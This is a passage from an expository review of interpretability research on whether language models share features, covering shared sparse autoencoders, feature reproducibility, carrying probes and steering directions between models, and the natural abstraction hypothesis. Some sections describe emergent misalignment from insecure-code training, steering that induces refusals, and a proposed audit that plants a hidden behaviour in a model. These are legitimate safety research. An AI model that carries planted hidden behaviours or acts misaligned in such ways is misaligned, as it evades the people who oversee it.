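Separately trained dictionaries may divide the same space differently, so an obvious remedy is to train a single dictionary for all the models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) does this for four language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from different companies and institutes: Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given feature, such as number 500, is supposed to mean the same thing in all four. Half of the training steps select the 128 active features by scaling the four models' activations to equal size and adding them up. The other half use the activations of one randomly chosen model, so that the dictionary also works when only one model is running. The loss trains each model's feature activations to reconstruct both its own representation and those of the other three.

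Sharing cost little. The common dictionary explained 96.6% as much of the variance as separate dictionaries did. When each model chose its features alone, an average of 59 of the 128 were common to all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. The team also measured how closely a feature's activity in one model followed its activity in another, and made the same measurement for several comparisons:

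| Comparison | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Single coordinates of different models, matched after training | 0.14 |
| Separate dictionaries for different models, matched after training | 0.45 |
| Separate dictionaries for one model, from different random starts | 0.77 |
| The shared dictionary, with each model choosing alone | 0.79 |

The third row is the most useful baseline because both dictionaries describe the same model, so any disagreement must come from the autoencoders. It uses only one pair of dictionaries for Qwen3, but it suggests that a perfect match between separately trained dictionaries isn't a realistic standard.

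In an August study, *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) mapped models into a shared space before training a dictionary of features on it. Each model had a linear map into the space, which has 3,072 dimensions, and another back out, with small networks in between that all the models shared. They trained the maps and networks on four models from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, then trained one sparse autoencoder on the shared space. The autoencoder has 32,768 features, with 32 active at a time. For the same text, the active features of two models had an overlap of 0.59 to 0.61, which means about 24 of the 32 were the same. Identical sets would have an overlap of 1, and chance is about 0.001. OLMo 2, which was not used to train the autoencoder, had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.61 with the others.

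### How much of the sharing comes from training

Both projects train models' codes to agree, so some of the agreement they report comes from the training itself. This matters most for the overlap of 0.6. The autoencoder receives only the models' positions in the shared space, not their own representations, and training has already pulled the positions for the same text together. OLMo was "unseen" only in the sense that the dictionary wasn't trained on it. Its adapter had learned to put each text at the average position of the four original models, so the dictionary was bound to find roughly the same features for OLMo as for the others.

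The experiment shows that a linear adapter is enough to bring a new model into the shared space. On new texts, OLMo's position for a passage was closest, among 3,600 candidates, to another model's position for the same passage more than 99% of the time. This is good evidence that the models' representations correspond, but weaker evidence that they divide into the same features.

Kim and colleagues also chose models that were likely to fit. Before training, they tested whether a linear map from Llama's representations could identify the matching representation in each candidate model. Four of the nine candidates passed, with accuracy at or near 99%. The other five, including Mistral-7B and a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, were all below 5%. Yet Mistral could use Llama's states in the Plato's Key experiment, and a smaller Gemma 3 model shares a dictionary with Llama in SharedSAE.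 The five models may therefore have failed more because of the particular map or layer than because they lack features in common with Llama. The overlap of 0.6 still applies only to models that passed.

The shared dictionary also loses information that the individual models use. When the team replaced a model's representation with the version rebuilt from the shared features, the model's next-token loss rose two to six times as much as it did with a dictionary trained for that model alone.

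Ognev and colleagues acknowledge that their training directly optimises two of their three tests of sharing, namely whether models choose the same features and whether the activations correlate. When they removed the requirement that one model's features rebuild the others' representations, in an earlier round of shorter runs, the median correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.70. Some of the agreement therefore comes from that requirement, but much of it doesn't. However, the models in those runs still chose their features together in half of the training steps.

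The third test is whether a feature means the same thing in each model, which training doesn't optimise for. For 88 of 90 features that the team picked out, a single description fitted all four models. The features' effects were less consistent, as scores for how strongly each feature influences the output had an average correlation of 0.48 between models. The arrangement of the feature directions also matched only loosely, with an RSA of 0.31 for the features all four models use, compared with zero for shuffled pairs. A feature can therefore respond to the same texts in two models but affect their outputs somewhat differently, so steering one model with another's feature directions may not have the same effect.

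Two further baselines would help show how much agreement the training creates. The first would attach a language model with random weights to a finished shared dictionary. If its features overlapped with the other models' nearly as much as OLMo's did, the overlap would reflect the adapters and the text rather than what models learn. Lan and colleagues ran a version of this control on features matched after training, comparing a trained Pythia model with a randomised one. Only about 1% of pairs survived their filters, and the similarity was very low. The second baseline would put two copies of one model, trained from different random starts, through the same shared training. Their overlap would show how high a score to expect when the models differ as little as possible.

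### Different dictionaries for the same model

Sparse autoencoders can learn different features even when they are trained on the same model. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer with the same data in the same order, changing only the random initialization. They searched for the one-to-one pairing of features with the highest average cosine similarity, once using the encoders' directions and once using the decoders'. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

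By this standard, two dictionaries for Pythia-160M had 42% of their features in common, and two for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had 30%. Llama's lower figure may have more to do with the size of its dictionaries than the size of the model, since they had four times as many features, and larger dictionaries overlapped less in Pythia too. Even among nine dictionaries for the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical dictionary's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well.

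TopK autoencoders gave less reproducible features than older designs with a sparsity penalty, and longer training increased the overlap. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's representations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 to examine more closely which features fail to recur. For each feature in a given dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 autoencoders contained a close match. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them, but many features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The average is higher than the earlier figures partly because the dictionaries were smaller and the matching rule was looser.

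The stable features contributed most to reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Removing unstable ones barely affected either, even when the team removed four times as many of them to compensate for their being active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial properties of the text. Their automatically written descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features.

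The unstable features didn't recur individually, but they covered similar regions of the space in different runs. A subspace computed from one run's unstable features captured most of the variation among another run's. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that different runs often learn different axes for the same region. They reproduced this in artificial data, where autoencoders recovered the right subspace but not the individual features that had generated it. In GPT-2, though, the unstable features had an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole space. Two regions that large would overlap considerably by chance, so the result is less striking than it would be for smaller ones.

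### Whether more data solves the problem

If the features differ because the autoencoders haven't trained on enough data, more data should make them match. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Extra data soon stopped helping with reconstruction. At 25 million tokens, the autoencoders already rebuilt the model's representations nearly as well as the reference did. The share of features that matched the reference, by the same strict rule that Paulo and Belrose used, kept rising. These are the results for a layer of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters:

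| Training tokens | TopK-type autoencoder | Older design with a sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

A dictionary can therefore score well on the usual measures even when most of its features do not recur in another run. Even these percentages may be too high. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, out of many thousands. This would be very unlikely unless the runs started from the same random weights, and dictionaries trained from different starting weights would probably match less well.

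They also prove that with enough data the features will match completely, but only if there is a single best dictionary and training finds it. The hexagon of colours does not meet the first condition, because if all six colours stay equally common, the screen's axes and the printer's remain equally good however much data there is. More data can remove disagreement caused by sampling error or unfinished training, but not disagreement between equally good solutions.

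### When a mismatch comes from the tool

Suppose researchers find a feature in one company's model that is active when a user's claim is false. They then train a sparse autoencoder on another company's model and find nothing like it. The second model may not have the feature. But if a new sparse autoencoder trained on the first model would also often miss it, the failed search is only weak evidence that the models differ.

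The correlations from SharedSAE give a rough idea of the size of this problem. Separate dictionaries matched at 0.77 when trained on the same model and at 0.45 when trained on different models, so a good part of the second figure's shortfall from 1 would remain even if the models were identical. The drop from 0.77 to 0.45 may reflect real differences, but part of it could still come from the autoencoders, because small differences between models may be enough to make the autoencoders learn different axes. Matching separate dictionaries therefore tends to understate what models have in common, while training a shared dictionary tends to overstate it.

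The team could make a better comparison by training several dictionaries for each model and keeping only the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs and built a new dictionary from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. If a feature appeared in almost every dictionary for the first model and in none of those for the second, the team would have good reason to think that the models differ. For features that don't recur even within one model, comparing the subspaces they cover makes more sense. The team could also skip the dictionaries and try to use a linear map to carry the one direction they care about from one model to the other.

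## Carrying interpretability tools from one model to another

The practical reason to care about convergence is that if models have similar representations, a finding about one model should also hold for the next. But work on one model produces several kinds of findings, and evidence that one kind carries over may be only weak evidence that the others do.

The team in the earlier example studied how one company's language model represents that a user's claim is false. It has tools, such as a probe that detects this representation and a steering direction that strengthens it. It may also have a description of the mechanism, for example that the middle layers compare the claim with stored facts and the later layers use the result to determine whether the model corrects the user. It also has some assurance that it hasn't missed anything important, such as a second representation that overrides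 the first in certain conversations.

A team can test directly whether a tool built for one model works in a second. A description of how the first model does a job carries over only if the second does the same job by the same steps, and a working tool is at best partial evidence that it does. Assurance is the hardest to carry over, because searching the first model cannot reveal something that exists only in the second. Almost all the experiments so far have been about tools.

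### Fitting a map and testing the result

Most studies follow roughly the same procedure, in which the source is the model a tool comes from and the target is the model that receives it:

1. Give both models the same prompts and record each model's state at a chosen layer, often at the last token. The prompts don't need labels.
2. Fit a linear map that predicts the target's states from the source's.
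3. Use the map to convert the tool.
4. Try the converted tool in the target, alongside the target's own version of the tool and random directions of the same length.

The usual method for the second step is ridge regression. It chooses the matrix W that minimises

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where X and Y are the tables of source and target states, with the averages subtracted, and λ sets a penalty on large weights. The penalty makes the map less likely to fit the given prompts perfectly and then fail on new ones. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that call software tools, adds a step by reducing each model's states to their largest principal components before fitting the regression.

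The result of the fourth step is often a recovery rate:

recovery = (carried tool's effect − effect with no tool) / (own tool's effect − effect with no tool)

Suppose a model shows some behaviour in 10% of its answers, its own steering direction raises this to 90%, and the carried direction raises it to 50%. The recovery is then 50%, because the carried direction produces 40 of the 80 percentage points gained with the model's own direction. The random directions serve as a control, since a large enough push in any direction can change a model's behaviour.

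### Why probes and steering directions need different rules

A steering direction is a movement from one state to another, while a probe is a rule for turning a state into a score. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, show why a linear map has to treat them differently. Let M_AB be the matrix that converts model A's states into model B's, and M_BA the matrix that converts them back. The rules are

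steering direction: d_B = M_AB d_A

probe: w_B = M_BAᵀ w_A

where ᵀ means swapping a matrix's rows and columns. For steering, map the starting state and the end state into B and subtract one from the other. Any fixed offset in the map cancels, leaving M_AB d_A. For a probe, the aim is to give each of B's states the score that A's probe would have given it. That means converting B's state h back into A's space and then applying the probe, so the score is w_A · (M_BA h), which equals (M_BAᵀ w_A) · h.

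In the five-word example, model C is model A with every vertical coordinate multiplied by six. The steering direction from "wolf" to "car" in A is (4, −2). The steering rule converts it to (4, −12), and adding that to C's "wolf" at (1, 12) gives C's "car" at (5, 0). The probe rule would convert it to (4, −0.33), and adding that to "wolf" gives (5, 11.67), which is far from "car".

Suppose a probe in A adds the two coordinates and classifies any input with a sum above 4 as a vehicle. The probe rule changes the probe's weights from (1, 1) to (1, 1/6), while the steering rule changes them to (1, 6).

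| Word | Score in A | Score in C, probe rule | Score in C, steering rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| cat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| wolf | 3 | 3 | 73 |
| car | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| bus | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Under the wrong rule, the wolf is classified as a vehicle more strongly than anything else. The choice of rule matters only for maps that stretch the space. The rules give the same answer between A and B, which differ by a rotation, because swapping the rows and columns of a rotation matrix gives its inverse.

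Sadeghi and Becker tested the rules on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using maps fitted on neutral text from Wikipedia. Transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81 to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. Transferred steering directions kept 44 to 93% of the effect of the target's own directions. Probes mapped into Gemma with the steering rule were nearly useless, keeping between −10% and 17% of the above-chance performance.

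Probes therefore seem to transfer more reliably than steering directions, but the gap may be smaller than it looks. The score for probes can't go above 1, and the target models' own probes were already close to that, so the score hides some of the loss. On a scale without this ceiling, the carried probes kept 65 to 79%, and they beat steering in 9 of 12 comparisons instead of 11. The maps also fitted the test texts worse than neutral text, so part of the loss in steering may come from the maps.

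Even within one model, the best probe was not the best steering direction. With side effects on unrelated text held equal, steering with the best truthfulness probe changed the model's answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the difference between the average states for true and false answers. So a good probe carried to a new model may not steer that model well.

### Three tools and 110 pairs of models

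*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest test of tool transfer. It covers 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Phi and Mistral families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. It tests transfer between every pair of models, 110 in total, counting each direction separately.

All three tools are differences between average states:

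- The refusal direction is the average state for harmful instructions minus the average for harmless ones. Adding it should make a model refuse harmless requests.
- The correctness direction comes from 50 questions with known answers and is the state for the right answer minus the average for the wrong ones. The team used it to choose among four options in ARC, a school science test, and TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.
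- The sentiment probe comes from 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable film reviews.

Two of these tools are for reading, but the team mapped all three forwards, from source to target. This is consistent with the probe rule because they weren't trying to reproduce the source's scores. They mapped the source's states for its labelled examples and built a new tool from the mapped states, so the target needed no labels of its own. The new tool should match the one the target would produce from its own states.

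The main finding is that the prompts used to fit the map largely decide how well a tool transfers. The team began with 5,400 ordinary questions from nine subject areas. They then added unlabelled prompts from the area where each tool works, such as more harmful and harmless instructions for the refusal direction. These are the average recovery rates:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal steering | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
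|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and the tool's own area | 102% | 88% | 98% |
| Ordinary questions and similar prompts from other datasets | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% |

The sentiment probe followed the same pattern, with 82% accuracy using the ordinary map and 90% with added reviews, which matched the target model's own probe. Random directions recovered at most 1% of refusal steering, left the sentiment probe's accuracy near chance, and led to worse answer choices than the model made without any tool.

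One example applied a refusal direction from Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) to Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters). Asked to name three jobs related to computer programming, Llama answered normally when the direction was transferred with the ordinary map. With the better map, it refused, just as it did with its own refusal direction.

The team measured the 102% recovery at a single steering strength for each target. Across the full range of strengths, recovery was 95%, so the 102% doesn't mean that carried directions are better than native ones. The 16% for ARC is also uncertain, since its confidence interval runs from −23% to 46%.

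For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough to recover 102% on average, though the worst of 500 runs recovered only 44%. On ARC, correctness improved more gradually, from 43% with 10 added questions to 88% with 200.

### How much work this saves

Transferring a refusal direction from another model saves no work, because one built directly in the target model from the same 16 prompts of each kind could recover 97%. Armstrong and colleagues treat the transfer as evidence that the two models have corresponding mechanisms, not as a way to save work.

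The other tools save some labelling. A direction built from the target's unlabelled states alone failed on ARC and was 22 points worse than the target's own probe on sentiment. But the carried ARC direction saved only about 25 labelled questions, which one person could write in an afternoon.

The team with a year of findings would benefit far more if transfer also worked for tools that take months to build. The experiment gives some reason to hope it would, because the method doesn't depend on how long a direction took to find. But a direction may be hard to find because activations vary little along it or because it appears only in unusual conversations, and in both cases a map between the models is also likely to lack data.

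### The coverage score

Armstrong and colleagues also derived a score that measures, without labels from the target, how well a map's data cover a given tool. Along a direction where the source's states vary a lot, ridge regression keeps almost all of the tool. Along a direction where they never vary, the map has nothing to learn from, and the penalty sets that part of the tool to zero. More exactly, if s is the sum of squared variation along one of the data's principal directions, the map keeps a fraction s/(s + λ) of the part of the tool that lies along it. The coverage score is the share of the tool's length that survives:

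c = ‖d S‖ / ‖d‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX

where d is the tool in the source, X is the source's table of states, and I is the identity matrix. The score runs from 0 to 1.

The score also limits how far the carried tool can point away from the target's own. Suppose the two models' states really are related by a matrix A, apart from an offset and random noise. On average, the target's own tool is then dA and the carried one is dSA, so the error is d(I − S)A. The squared lengths of the kept part dS and the lost part d(I − S) add up to at most ‖d‖², so the lost part can't be longer than ‖d‖√(1 − c²). The matrix A can stretch it by at most ‖A‖. Dividing by the length of the target's own tool gives

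sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²), with κ = ‖A‖ ‖d‖ / ‖dA‖

where θ is the angle between the two tools.

In the five-word example, a rotation matches models A and B exactly, but it has to be estimated from data. If the map is fitted with λ = 1 on "dog", "cat", "car" and "bus", it sees only words that lie on the horizontal axis in model A. The direction from tame to wild is vertical, so its coverage is 0 and the fitted map sends it to zero. The tool is lost in the transfer even though an exact map exists.

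Adding one unlabelled wild animal, a fox at (2, 2) in A and (−2, 2) in B, raises coverage to 0.74. The carried direction then points within about 2 degrees of B's own. The formula only guarantees an angle below 42 degrees, so its bound can be far above the actual angle. More wild animals would bring the coverage close to 1.

In this example κ is 1, its lowest possible value, because a rotation doesn't stretch anything. Between A and C, κ would be 6 for a horizontal direction because any leftover vertical error grows sixfold, so the same coverage would guarantee much less.

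On the real models, runs with higher coverage tended to have higher recovery. Across more than 16,000 runs, the rank correlation was about 0.7 for refusal and correctness and 0.45 for sentiment. Refusal runs with a coverage score of at least 0.95 had an average recovery of 99%, compared with 4% for those below 0.8. For ARC, the ordinary prompts included 600 questions, but these didn't provide the coverage needed for the correctness direction, which works on a question followed by a possible answer. The map had never been fitted on text in that format.

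The coverage score is useful for checking whether a map has the right kind of data, but not for choosing between models. When the team held the map's training data fixed, coverage didn't predict which pairs would do better at refusal. They had more success putting mapped states into the target model and measuring how much its next-token predictions changed. With the ordinary map, picking the source model with the smallest change raised average refusal recovery from 54% to 67%. Picking the best source in hindsight would have given 80%.

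### Why some maps fail on new subjects

Coverage also explains an earlier negative result. *Thinking in Different Spaces* (2026), by three of the same researchers, fitted maps between models in 20 pairings, each on 200 questions from one kind of reasoning. When tested on another kind, the maps failed in every pairing, in both directions. The researchers concluded that models keep different domains in separate parts of their space and that each domain needs its own data.

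In November, Armstrong and colleagues repeated this with nine subject areas. A map fitted on one area had an average R² of 0.48 on new prompts from that area and −1.94 on the other eight, much worse than guessing the average state. One map fitted on all nine areas reached 0.47, but a map fitted on eight failed on the ninth, with an R² of −0.62. So a single linear map can work for many subjects if it is fitted on data from each of them.

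### Transfer without a trend in size

With good coverage, the refusal direction recovered 102% of the native effect both within and between model families, and the size gap between the two models made almost no difference. A direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model produced 101% of the native effect in a 70-billion-parameter one, and the reverse transfer reached 96%. These results give no sign that tools transfer better between large models than between small ones, which we would expect if convergence with scale made tools transferable.

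ARC was the exception, because larger sources did better there. Recovery from the two smallest models ranged from −25% to 89% depending on the target, while every source with at least 2.6 billion parameters averaged 86% or more. Sources seem to need a minimum level of competence, rather than improving steadily with size. The smallest models' correctness directions barely worked on ARC even in those models, so there was little to transfer.

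The transfer therefore requires less than the Platonic Representation Hypothesis claims. The two models' representations need to correspond roughly linearly in the region where the tool works, and the map between them needs data from that region. The measurements support the first condition. At half depth, the CKA between models averaged 0.84, compared with 0.01 for shuffled prompts, and a nonlinear map improved R² by only about 0.05 over a linear one. Neither condition requires models to become more alike, so evidence against convergence between text and images is no reason to expect these tools to fail between language models.

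Lack of access is still a practical obstacle to moving a tool between companies. Fitting a map requires the internal states of both models, and companies rarely let outsiders see those of their strongest models. This was not an obstacle for the 11 models, which all have public weights.

### Small models steering larger ones

Earlier studies mostly transferred tools between models of different sizes in the same family. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, some affine map approximately converts one model's states at a certain layer into the other's, for any input of the kind they were trained on. They reasoned that both models learn from a common set of features and each keeps a different projection of it.

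Researchers fitted maps from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to the 9-billion-parameter version. Steering directions transferred from the small model made the large one mention dogs, write in capitals or switch to French. On a set of multiple-choice tasks, the large model's answers when steered with transferred directions correlated strongly with its answers when steered with its own. However, their formula adds the map's fixed offset to the steering direction, although the offset should cancel. Adding it would shift every transferred direction the same way, regardless of what the direction was for.

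Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, found a way to fit the map without running either model. A language model uses an output vector for each token to score it as a possible next token. Their method, Emb2Emb, fits a linear map between two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens, then applies it to steering directions from the middle layers. This works because a change in the middle layers that favours certain words can persist in the residual stream to the end of the network. In most of their tests on Llama 3 and GPT-2, transferred directions for behaviours such as flattery or a preference for short-term rewards had similar effects to the receiving model's own. The method needs a shared vocabulary, so it doesn't directly apply between most companies' models.

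In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of maps between models, one each way, so that each approximately undid the other. They used the maps on two sizes of Gemma 2 to transfer directions that switch the language of a reply. This worked on average, but for some languages the transferred direction did about as well as the receiving model's own, while for others it did almost nothing. More common languages tended to transfer better, perhaps because the map had more data on them. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well.

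### Effects that any direction could produce

The most discouraging result comes from *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026). Researchers had already found that training a model on insecure code can make it behave badly on unrelated requests. Syed trained four small models from different families this way and counted how many of 115 answers contained unwanted code, which is a rather narrow sign of the problem. The tool was a model's average internal state after this training minus its average internal state before.

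Subtracting a model's own direction removed the unwanted code from between 21 and 51 of the answers, depending on the model. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length had a much smaller effect. Directions carried over from another model removed the code from between 13 and 46 answers in 6 of the 12 pairs. But in all six pairs, a random direction had at least half as large an effect, so these removals aren't good evidence that the directions work across models.

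The length of the carried tool and the data used to fit the maps may explain the failure. Random directions had little effect on Qwen when they were as long as Qwen's own tool, but a large effect when they were as long as the one carried from Gemma. The carried tool was therefore probably much longer, and a large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model. Syed also fitted the maps on states from before the insecure-code training. The tool measures a change that this training caused, so the maps may have been fitted with almost no data in the direction of that change. If so, Armstrong and colleagues' account would predict the failure, but nobody has checked this by repeating Syed's experiment with data that covers that direction better.

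Other results are harder to interpret. In 2025, Oozeer and colleagues carried steering directions between models of up to 3 billion parameters with maps fitted on each task's own data, but Bello and colleagues describe their results for affine maps as mixed or negative. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), Agarwal tried all 20 pairings of five models. Carried directions had the intended effect 71% of the time and native ones 68%, which isn't a significant difference. A baseline scored 66%, so this measure barely separates the methods. Agarwal also found that transfer got worse below about 1.7 billion parameters, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' two smallest targets recovered 97% and 102% of refusal steering, a discrepancy that may be due to the different maps.

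### Circuits, dictionaries and unknown behaviour

Armstrong and colleagues tested only single directions, not circuits. A circuit is a set of components in different layers that together perform a computation, such as comparing a claim with a remembered fact, and it is the closest researchers have to a full description of a mechanism. A map at one layer can't transfer a circuit, because the target model may divide the components differently among its layers. If a transferred direction works, both models have something with the same effect at the chosen point, but they could still compute it in different ways.

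In one example from Chen and colleagues, a feature in GPT-2 Small reduces the activity of an attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. After they mapped the feature into GPT-2 Medium, it still reduced the activity of one head, but it also increased the activity of another. Someone who relied on a description of the feature based on the smaller model would have missed this second effect.

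There have been only limited tests of carrying learned dictionaries of features between models. Chen and colleagues carried sparse autoencoders between sizes of the same family, using the reverse map for the encoder and the forward map for the decoder. The carried dictionaries were better than random ones but clearly worse than dictionaries trained on the target model. In Gemma 2, the share of variation left unexplained rose from 21% to 42%. One reason is that a dictionary from a narrower model can't represent the extra dimensions of a wider one. Still, starting further training from a carried dictionary cut the computation needed by 30 to 50%. Training a shared dictionary on several models at once removes the need to carry one between them.

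Carried tools have been tested least as a way to confirm that nothing was missed. Even on familiar subjects, the map fitted on all nine areas left about half the variation in the target's states unexplained. More prompts would reduce this, and some of the remainder may be unimportant detail. But some of it may be information that the source doesn't represent, which no carried tool would reveal. Coverage can't detect this information either, because calculating it requires a tool and examples of what the tool is for. If a model behaves differently in a situation nobody thought to include in the prompts, neither the map nor the coverage score will reveal it.

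Researchers could test this by planting a hidden behaviour in one of two otherwise similar models. Two other teams would then look for the behaviour, one using a full set of tools from the clean model and the other studying the altered model from scratch. The researchers would compare the two teams' success in finding it.

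## Whether a shared representation must be readable by people

A probe that works in two companies' models is useful only if somebody knows what it detects. The team in the running example chose in advance to detect whether a user's claim is false. But most of what a large model represents has no such label. If two models share a feature that nobody understands, transferring it from one to the other doesn't make it easier to understand.

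Some researchers hope that convergence will help make models' representations readable by people. If capable models arrive at the same concepts because those concepts fit the world, and people's concepts fit the world too, then people should be able to recognise the concepts the models share.

### Three meanings of "readable"

A feature is readable, in the loosest sense, if a person can name what it tracks, for example by looking through the texts that activate it most and labeling it "names of months".

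A stricter sense requires the person to predict from the feature what the model will do. A name isn't always enough for this. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that makes the word "John" more likely, both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatically written description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John, so a person who relied on it would miss this effect. Conversely, an engineer may know that adding a certain direction makes a model refuse more requests, but have no good name for what the direction represents.

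Predictions are also easy to get right on familiar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes testing whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is more informative than just reading the prompt. Its suggested test cases include gibberish and jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's restrictions).

In the strictest sense, a model is readable if a person can understand it as a whole, meaning why it does what it does and what it would do in cases nobody has tried. A model could be readable feature by feature, as in the first sense, and still be far from readable in this one.

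### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The argument that convergence will make models' representations readable by people assumes that capable learners converge on the real structure of the world and that people are capable learners. It concludes that models will have the same concepts we do. Huh and colleagues' hypothesis mainly concerns the first assumption, while the natural abstraction hypothesis covers the whole argument.

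In *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth claims that for most systems, the information that matters far away from the system is much smaller than a full description of it, and that these small summaries are the concepts people typically use. He also claims that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. His Topos Institute slides, *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, add that something like this must often be true for science to work as it does.

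*The Telephone Theorem* describes what information survives "far away", which can mean distant in space, later in time, or several causes removed. It takes its name from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is a number from 1 to 100. Nine times in ten, each player repeats it correctly. Otherwise the player replaces it with a random number, choosing an odd number if it was odd and an even number if it was even. After 50 players, the chance that everyone has repeated the number correctly is about 0.5%, but the last number is certain to match the first in being odd or even. In general, according to the theorem, the only information that survives in the long run is what every step preserves exactly.

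Similarly, in a sealed, insulated box of gas, collisions soon scramble the positions and speeds of the molecules, so knowing them now doesn't help predict the state of the gas much later. The total energy stays the same, so it is useful to track for any learner that has to make that prediction.

This gives very different learners a reason to agree, because what survives depends on the gas and not on who studies it. A commenter on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project update* suspected that human-like concepts might come out of the mathematics because people had chosen the mathematics. The reply was that most of the key results don't explicitly involve an observer.

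That answers the objection for the theorem, but learners still differ in what they need to predict. In the telephone game, the fourth player can do well by remembering the number itself, which the three players before have all repeated correctly 73% of the time. Only a player far down the line should remember only whether it is odd or even. In *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, Soto (2024) raises a related objection in a conversation with Wentworth, that which abstractions are natural depends on one's goals. Pressure is useful for designing a boiler, but it would be little use to a being that cared about the path of one particular molecule.

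Whether people can read a shared representation may also depend on how much a learner can remember. *Natural abstraction convergent preferences over information* gives formal cases in which the natural abstractions of different sizes are orthogonal, roughly meaning they have nothing in common. If that happens in practice, a model that can hold a much larger summary than a person can might keep different information instead of adding detail to human concepts.

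The theorem also does not prove the claim about people. It describes which information lasts, but experiments would have to test whether human concepts such as "lighthouse" or "flattery" correspond to that information.

### What image models share with people

The best evidence in favour comes from Hebart's team, which examined what the recurring dimensions in 162 image models were about. The team had derived 50 dimensions for each model from the model's similarities among 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight of zero or more, so one dimension might have large weights for food and weights near zero for everything else.

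To find out how widely a dimension was shared, the team paired it with a counterpart in each of the other models and averaged the squared cosine between their lists of weights:

universality = average of cos²(w, w′) over the other models

After a correction for chance, scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated analyses of a single model agreed at about 0.84, which sets the practical maximum, so the most widely shared dimensions reached roughly two-thirds of it.

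The team then showed people the 64 photographs with the largest weights on a dimension and asked what the photographs had in common. Raters found no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with only 4% of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% reflected a shared kind of object or idea, sometimes along with a similar appearance. So in these models, widely shared dimensions are much more likely to be readable in the first sense than those peculiar to one model.

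Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, a region that helps them recognise objects (correlation 0.74), and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). The effect was smaller within individual models. The more universal half of a model's dimensions predicted people's choice 42% of the time, compared with 37% for the other half and 33% for guessing.

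The closest thing to an experiment involved nine models that researchers had trained further to match human judgements of similarity. Eight of them became more universal, which makes it less likely that the link is a coincidence of which models were in the collection.

Still, the choice of photographs may have made this result more likely. They all show everyday objects that people already have words for, so a dimension that separates the objects well is likely to be one that people can name. Hebart's team also notes that the models lean towards tasks people find useful, a shared bias that could itself make the models alike. Satellite images, or patterns that matter to no human task, would be a harder test.

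Two of the results count against the argument from convergence, however strong the link with people is. First, universality was unrelated to a model's size (correlation 0.08) or accuracy (−0.04), so if sharing makes a dimension readable, the larger or more accurate models still didn't have more dimensions that people can read. Second, the model-specific dimensions contributed as much to each model's overall pattern of similarities as the universal ones did, so someone who could name every universal dimension would still miss a large part of how the model arranges objects.

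### Where brains and image models part

The second premise, that people are capable learners, is true but gives the argument little support, because brains and networks can both recognise objects well but in different ways. Mineault lists four gaps between brains and networks, beginning with prediction and geometry.

Networks account for only about half of the variation in the responses of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, and this has hardly improved in ten years. Mineault cites work by Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) in which image models above roughly 70% accuracy on a standard test predicted these neurons less well than less accurate models did. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that more training data kept making models' behaviour more like people's, while the match between the models' representations and neurons' responses levelled off.

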